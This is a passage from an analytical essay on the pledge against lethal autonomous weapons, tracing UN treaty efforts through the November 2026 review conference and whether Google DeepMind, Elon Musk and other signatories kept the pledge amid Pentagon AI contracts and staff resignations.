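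World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* recounts that opponents of landmines took their cause outside the CCW after a single failed review conference in 1996, and opponents of cluster munitions did the same after 2006. The campaign against autonomous weapons stayed longer, for two rounds of conferences. The pandemic slowed it, and in 2020 it still had no government willing to lead a separate process the way Canada had for landmines.

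Support grew as the demand became less specific. By late 2022 more than 70 countries saw an urgent need for "internationally agreed rules and limits", according to Human Rights Watch (2022). That phrase could mean a ban or much weaker measures. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for new international rules by 2026.

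Supporters also went to the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote, though they are not binding. The Assembly's disarmament committee passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023, by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Computer Weekly lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the opponents, and China and Israel among those abstaining. In 2024 the committee voted 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, for another resolution, which set up talks in New York open to every state. The vote in 2025 was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and in October 2026, 163 states voted in favour.

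These totals are not comparable with the count of 30 states that wanted a ban, because a government could vote for the 2023 resolution and still oppose any treaty. The Italian campaigners quoted by Atlas of Wars welcomed that resolution but admitted that it stopped short of calling for negotiations. Small changes in the totals also mean little. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains that the number in favour of the 2024 resolution rose from 161 to 166 when the full Assembly confirmed it, because five more states, including Grenada and Botswana, recorded a vote.

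### The case against binding rules

Human Rights Watch (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting the consensus rule in Geneva. The United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). That law already forbids attacks on civilians whatever the weapon, so on this view a treaty would add little. In 2021 the United States suggested a "non-binding code of conduct".

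American opposition to international rules on military AI has since hardened. The United States supported a broader resolution on the subject in 2024 but opposed it in 2025 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology.

Other governments ask why regulation should come now, and whether anyone could verify compliance. Verification is the harder problem for campaigners. An inspector would need to examine a drone's software, and the owner could install a different version the next day. A state that kept to the treaty could not be sure that its rivals were doing the same.

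The campaigners' reply to the point about existing law is better. The law forbids commanders to attack civilians, but it does not settle how much control they must keep over a weapon, and states have argued about that since 2014. If each government sets its own limit, those that most want the weapons will probably set the loosest. Walsh's comparison with chemical weapons helps somewhat on verification, but it would do little to reassure an army that expected to fight a cheating state.

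### The review conference of November 2026

Guterres had set a deadline of 2026. In August that year, the Red Cross's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, again called for a legally binding instrument (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). On 5 September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The lack of an agreed definition had been a problem for the campaign since 2015.

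On 22 October a group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, asked for a mandate to negotiate. Bot Mutiny reports that, under the plan, an expert group would meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol the same year. The CCW's members gathered in Geneva on 16 November for their review conference, which is held about every five years. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports that Guterres urged them in a video message to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

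According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the delegates settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. They did not say what it should contain or whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. Unlike earlier mandates, this one gives the delegates a date and an instrument to work on. But it keeps the consensus rule, so Russia or any other member can still block the result in 2028.

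ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Nakamitsu, Brazil's ambassador and several campaigners on the outcome. None of them mentions the pledge, although one of the campaigners, Tegmark, had announced it in Stockholm. He complained that states thought it "sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Scholars also credit other efforts for the progress that was made. Rosert and Sauer report that governments almost unanimously credit the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with getting autonomous weapons onto the UN's agenda, years before the pledge. Belfield gives AI researchers a share of that credit, but for their work with the Campaign and their earlier letters. The pledge may have encouraged diplomats who already wanted a treaty, but it didn't address the reasons other governments had for blocking one in 2026.

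## What Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and other signatories did next

Signatories could keep the pledge in their own work even though they could not make governments agree on a treaty. This took no effort for some, such as the dentist and the architecture firm on the list. It became difficult in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted drone software and AI models from companies whose leaders had signed. Google DeepMind had signed as an organisation, and Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Jeff Dean had signed as individuals. Elon Musk had signed only for himself.

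### Google's promises, 2014 to 2025

DeepMind's founders had sought a limit on military work years before the pledge. According to Hassabis, the agreement to sell the company to Google in 2014 specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind" would serve military or intelligence purposes. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026, quotes that account in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. The term was much broader than the pledge, since it would also have ruled out military logistics. But after the sale, Google owned DeepMind, the company that could have held Google to the agreement.

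Google made its own promise in 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands signed a petition, several people resigned, and Google chose not to renew the contract, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. The company then published AI principles ruling out AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. This included weapons that a human fires, which the pledge does not cover. It was less clear whether the principles covered a general-purpose model that an army might later use for targeting, and Google could rewrite them at any time.

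In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and put the combined unit in charge of Gemini, its main family of AI models. DeepMind had been a research laboratory when it signed the pledge, but it was now building the models that Google sells to governments. Hassabis still ran the merged unit and its name was still on the list of signatories, although one could argue that the unit was a new body that had never signed.

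On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, announced revised principles without the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. When asked about military work in a later interview, Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental principle had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that the world had become more dangerous. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) responds that a principle is something you commit to in advance so that you cannot talk yourself out of it later.

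Turner is right that Google's policy changed, because a company that has ruled out a kind of weapon does not weigh that weapon's benefits case by case. But he goes too far in suggesting that the revision itself appears to violate the 2018 pledge, since Google could drop its general ban on weapons and still refuse to work on autonomous ones.

### The drone-swarm contest

Early in 2026 the Pentagon ran a $100 million prize contest for voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms. Google's submission was successful, but the company withdrew on 11 February. According to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), which draws on internal records and people briefed on the matter, the decision followed an ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing".

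Google gave up a chance at a large prize, and probably at later contracts. This is the best-documented case of restraint at a company with signatories among its leaders. It is weaker evidence that the pledge restrained anyone, because Google itself had never signed and an ethics review could have reached the same result without the pledge. Google's withdrawal also did little to stigmatise the weapons, because it officially cited resources rather than ethics.

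On 16 February, Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that Musk's SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI were competing in the contest, citing people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg noted that Musk was among those who had argued against "new tools for killing people", a phrase from the 2015 letter, which he also signed.

Whether this breaks his promise depends partly on who chooses the swarm's targets. The contest includes targeting phases as well as flying in formation. If an operator points out one vehicle and orders an attack, a human has chosen the target and the weapon would fall outside the pledge. The pledge would cover a swarm that is told to clear a valley and whose software decides whom to attack. The contest's description uses the word "autonomous", but that doesn't make clear which kind the Pentagon wants, and entering the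 contest still falls short of delivering a weapon.

SpaceX and xAI did not sign the pledge, so they did not break it, but Musk signed it and controls both companies. A pledge that barred him from writing targeting code himself but let him have his employees write it would make little sense. If the swarm is meant to choose human targets, he has broken his promise not to "support" such weapons, and probably also his promise not to "participate in" developing them.

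### The Pentagon contract of April 2026

The Pentagon was meanwhile pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused in February because it would not drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and telling defence contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demand.

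Google accepted on 27 April. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes the main terms. The Pentagon may use Google's models in classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose". Google and the Pentagon agree that the models are not meant for, and "should not" be used for, domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". Google cannot veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

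The sentence about intended use is Google's stated red line. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not", unlike "shall not", puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. He added that autonomous targeting can sometimes be lawful, so "lawful" does not exclude it either. The phrase "appropriate" oversight, like the Pentagon's older phrase about appropriate human judgment, leaves open what counts as appropriate.

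On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). SpaceX was another. How the Pentagon uses Gemini is much harder to establish than the deal itself, perhaps even for Google. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini were still too large and slow to run inside something like a drone, and that he was more worried about the precedent for later systems.

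There is no public evidence that Google DeepMind has participated in making a lethal autonomous weapon. A model on a server could still help pick targets, but if a person approves each strike, the weapon falls outside the pledge's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The charge against DeepMind and its leaders therefore depends on what the pledge means by "support".

### Protests and resignations at Google

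Google's staff had tried to stop the deal. In February Turner organised a petition asking Dean, by then chief scientist of Google DeepMind, to block any contract that crossed basic red lines. Turner counts about 250 signatures, while Transformer reports over 100. Just before the signing, more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal* quotes their objection to "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses of AI, including lethal autonomous weapons.

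Google did not announce the deal internally, and staff learned of it from news stories passed around in group chats. Management told them in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military. DeepMind employees in London then sought union recognition to end military use of their work. Fortune (2026) reports that 98 per cent of the union members who voted backed the bid, though DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted.

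Collins (2026) reports in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, resigned in June. Turner left the same month, and two more DeepMind employees, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori had stopped work the day after the April deal became public, using sick leave and holiday.

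After a letter with hundreds of signatures, only a handful of staff publicly resigned, far fewer than the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers would have suggested. The comparison is rough, because a contract for a general model is not a weapons project, and some staff may have left quietly or privately threatened to leave.

The staff also had less power than in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining position and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. In 2024, Google had fired more than two dozen people who protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. Competitors had accepted similar terms, so Google could tell its staff that if it refused, it would risk being treated as Anthropic had been.

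These resignations are the clearest examples of people making personal sacrifices over military AI. Turner was unemployed when he published his account. According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, Liguori criticised Google in public despite a lifetime ban in her contract, and Google did not tell its UK staff until November that it would not enforce that clause against people who had left. But all four gave Google's military contracts, rather than having signed the 2018 pledge, as their reason for resigning.

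Restraint by signatories is harder to see than violations. A company with military customers, such as Clearpath, can keep its promise for years by not bidding on autonomous weapons contracts, and the press doesn't report bids that were never made. Press coverage will therefore make signatories look less faithful to the pledge than they are, though it is hard to estimate by how much.

### Turner's argument

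Turner published his full case on 15 July. He argues that Google DeepMind's leaders promised not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, but their company now supplies its best AI to a military that wants such weapons and has signed away the right to refuse particular uses. He concludes that anyone who signed the pledge and continues to build that AI is supporting the weapons. He sees three honest options for such a person: resign, openly give up the pledge and say why, or argue publicly that the job is compatible with it.

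The argument depends mostly on whether supplying a general model counts as supporting a weapon. Unlike an academic whose published pedestrian detector ends up in a weapon, Google knows its customer, negotiated the terms and agreed to adjust the model's safeguards on request. Its leaders could cite the sentence stating that the models are not intended for autonomous weapons. Turner answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility", which seems right for someone who chose not to see how their product is used.

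Google DeepMind broke the wider promise in April 2026 if "support" includes knowingly supplying a buyer who wants the weapons while having no right to refuse that use, but not if support must be aimed at a particular weapon. The first reading fits the text better, because the signatories had already promised not to "participate in" development and must have meant something more by "support". It applies most clearly to Hassabis, who ran the unit, and to Dean, who co-led Gemini. A signatory who works on translation elsewhere in Google has a much better defence.

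Turner's argument about what Dean did in private is weaker. He had lunch with Dean in March and wanted him to threaten to leave if Google signed. He guesses that Dean never made the threat, because otherwise the contract would contain at least some binding limits. But Dean might have made the threat without changing the contract, since Turner himself accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the limits he had drafted.

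The pledge does not clearly require such a threat. A signatory could also stop contributing to Gemini and stay at Google in another role, an option Turner does not list. His demand for an explanation is easier to defend because it does not depend on how "support" is read. The pledge has no procedure for leaving, so a signatory who says nothing still appears to stand by it. Turner thinks this makes the next promise from the same people worth less.

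Turner also criticises researchers outside Google. Stuart Russell, a signatory, agreed at a conference in February to push the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he leads, to support AI companies against government coercion. He also promised to poll its members. Turner says neither a statement of support nor the poll appeared, though Russell said on stage that the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic was an "extortion racket". Turner also says that Yoshua Bengio stayed publicly silent.

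None of this breaks the pledge, which covers the signatories' own work and does not oblige them to speak out. But it matters for Bengio's theory that the pledge would work through shame, because shaming a company requires respected people to name it, and Turner found very few such people when he looked.

### Dean, Hassabis and the case for staying

Dean did more in public than Google's other executives. In February he posted that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment of the US Constitution, and by Turner's account he also spoke out against using AI in lethal autonomous weapons. In March he and AI researchers at rival companies signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that the signatures from Google employees made some officials more wary of relying on Google. But after Google signed its own contract, Transformer found that Dean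 had said nothing about it.

On 5 August Dean announced that he was leaving Google after 27 years to start a company, Discovery Loop, with several colleagues. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google will invest in the company. Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honoured his pledge by leaving, but acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon deal. Leaving ended Dean's work on Gemini, but he had stayed for three months after the contract, and if he left for other reasons, his departure is little evidence of how binding the promise was.

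Hassabis stepped down as chief executive the same day and became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Google's parent company, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). His argument for staying inside Google predates the contract. He told his biographer that he first wanted safety guarantees from Google that did not depend on trust, but decided to build "real trust" instead so that he would be "at the table" when safety questions came up.

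This argument has some merit. If everyone with scruples leaves, their replacements may have fewer. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces a report in which a DeepMind employee told the BBC that recruits at the start of their careers could fill the empty posts. The withdrawal from the drone contest also shows that an internal review could still stop a project. Turner accepts that example but points out that the April contract does not require the Pentagon to tell Google about each use, so the next objectionable project may never come up for review.

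Turner asks what Hassabis's involvement achieved and finds no binding concession in the contract. He allows that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but outsiders have no way to check. Google told the BBC that it follows "a consistent process" for reviewing public-sector contracts, including compliance with its AI principles. That does not explain how a signatory can reconcile the contract with the pledge, and Turner's updated essay includes no explanation from Dean or Hassabis.

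### Contracts, auditors and laws

Turner concludes that "society cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm". He wants binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that managers cannot quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation. Before the deal, he wrote a 25-page proposal along these lines and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never gave Turner their assessment.

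Turner's draft is much more precise than the pledge. It would bar the company's AI from systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, but would allow defences against incoming munitions. A neutral auditor would check compliance. A seven-member review body would advise on contracts, and the company's AI staff would receive a yearly report that included any cases where management overruled that body.

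Hassabis has argued against such structures, saying that a governance board would probably make the wrong choice under real pressure. Turner replies that a single executive faces the same pressure with less transparency, and with shares and friendships at stake. That is a good answer, but Turner's own design depended on the chief scientist to appoint the review body. Dean did not adopt the idea, and by August he had left.

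Contracts have a similar weakness. The contract for DeepMind's 2014 sale did not keep the company's technology out of military hands. A binding limit in the Pentagon contract would have required the Pentagon to agree, or Google to walk away if it refused, so it would still have depended on someone standing firm. A law would not depend on the seller's courage in the same way. Turner calls hoping for one "a painful endeavor", but he thinks people should at least stop telling themselves "that a seat at the table works".
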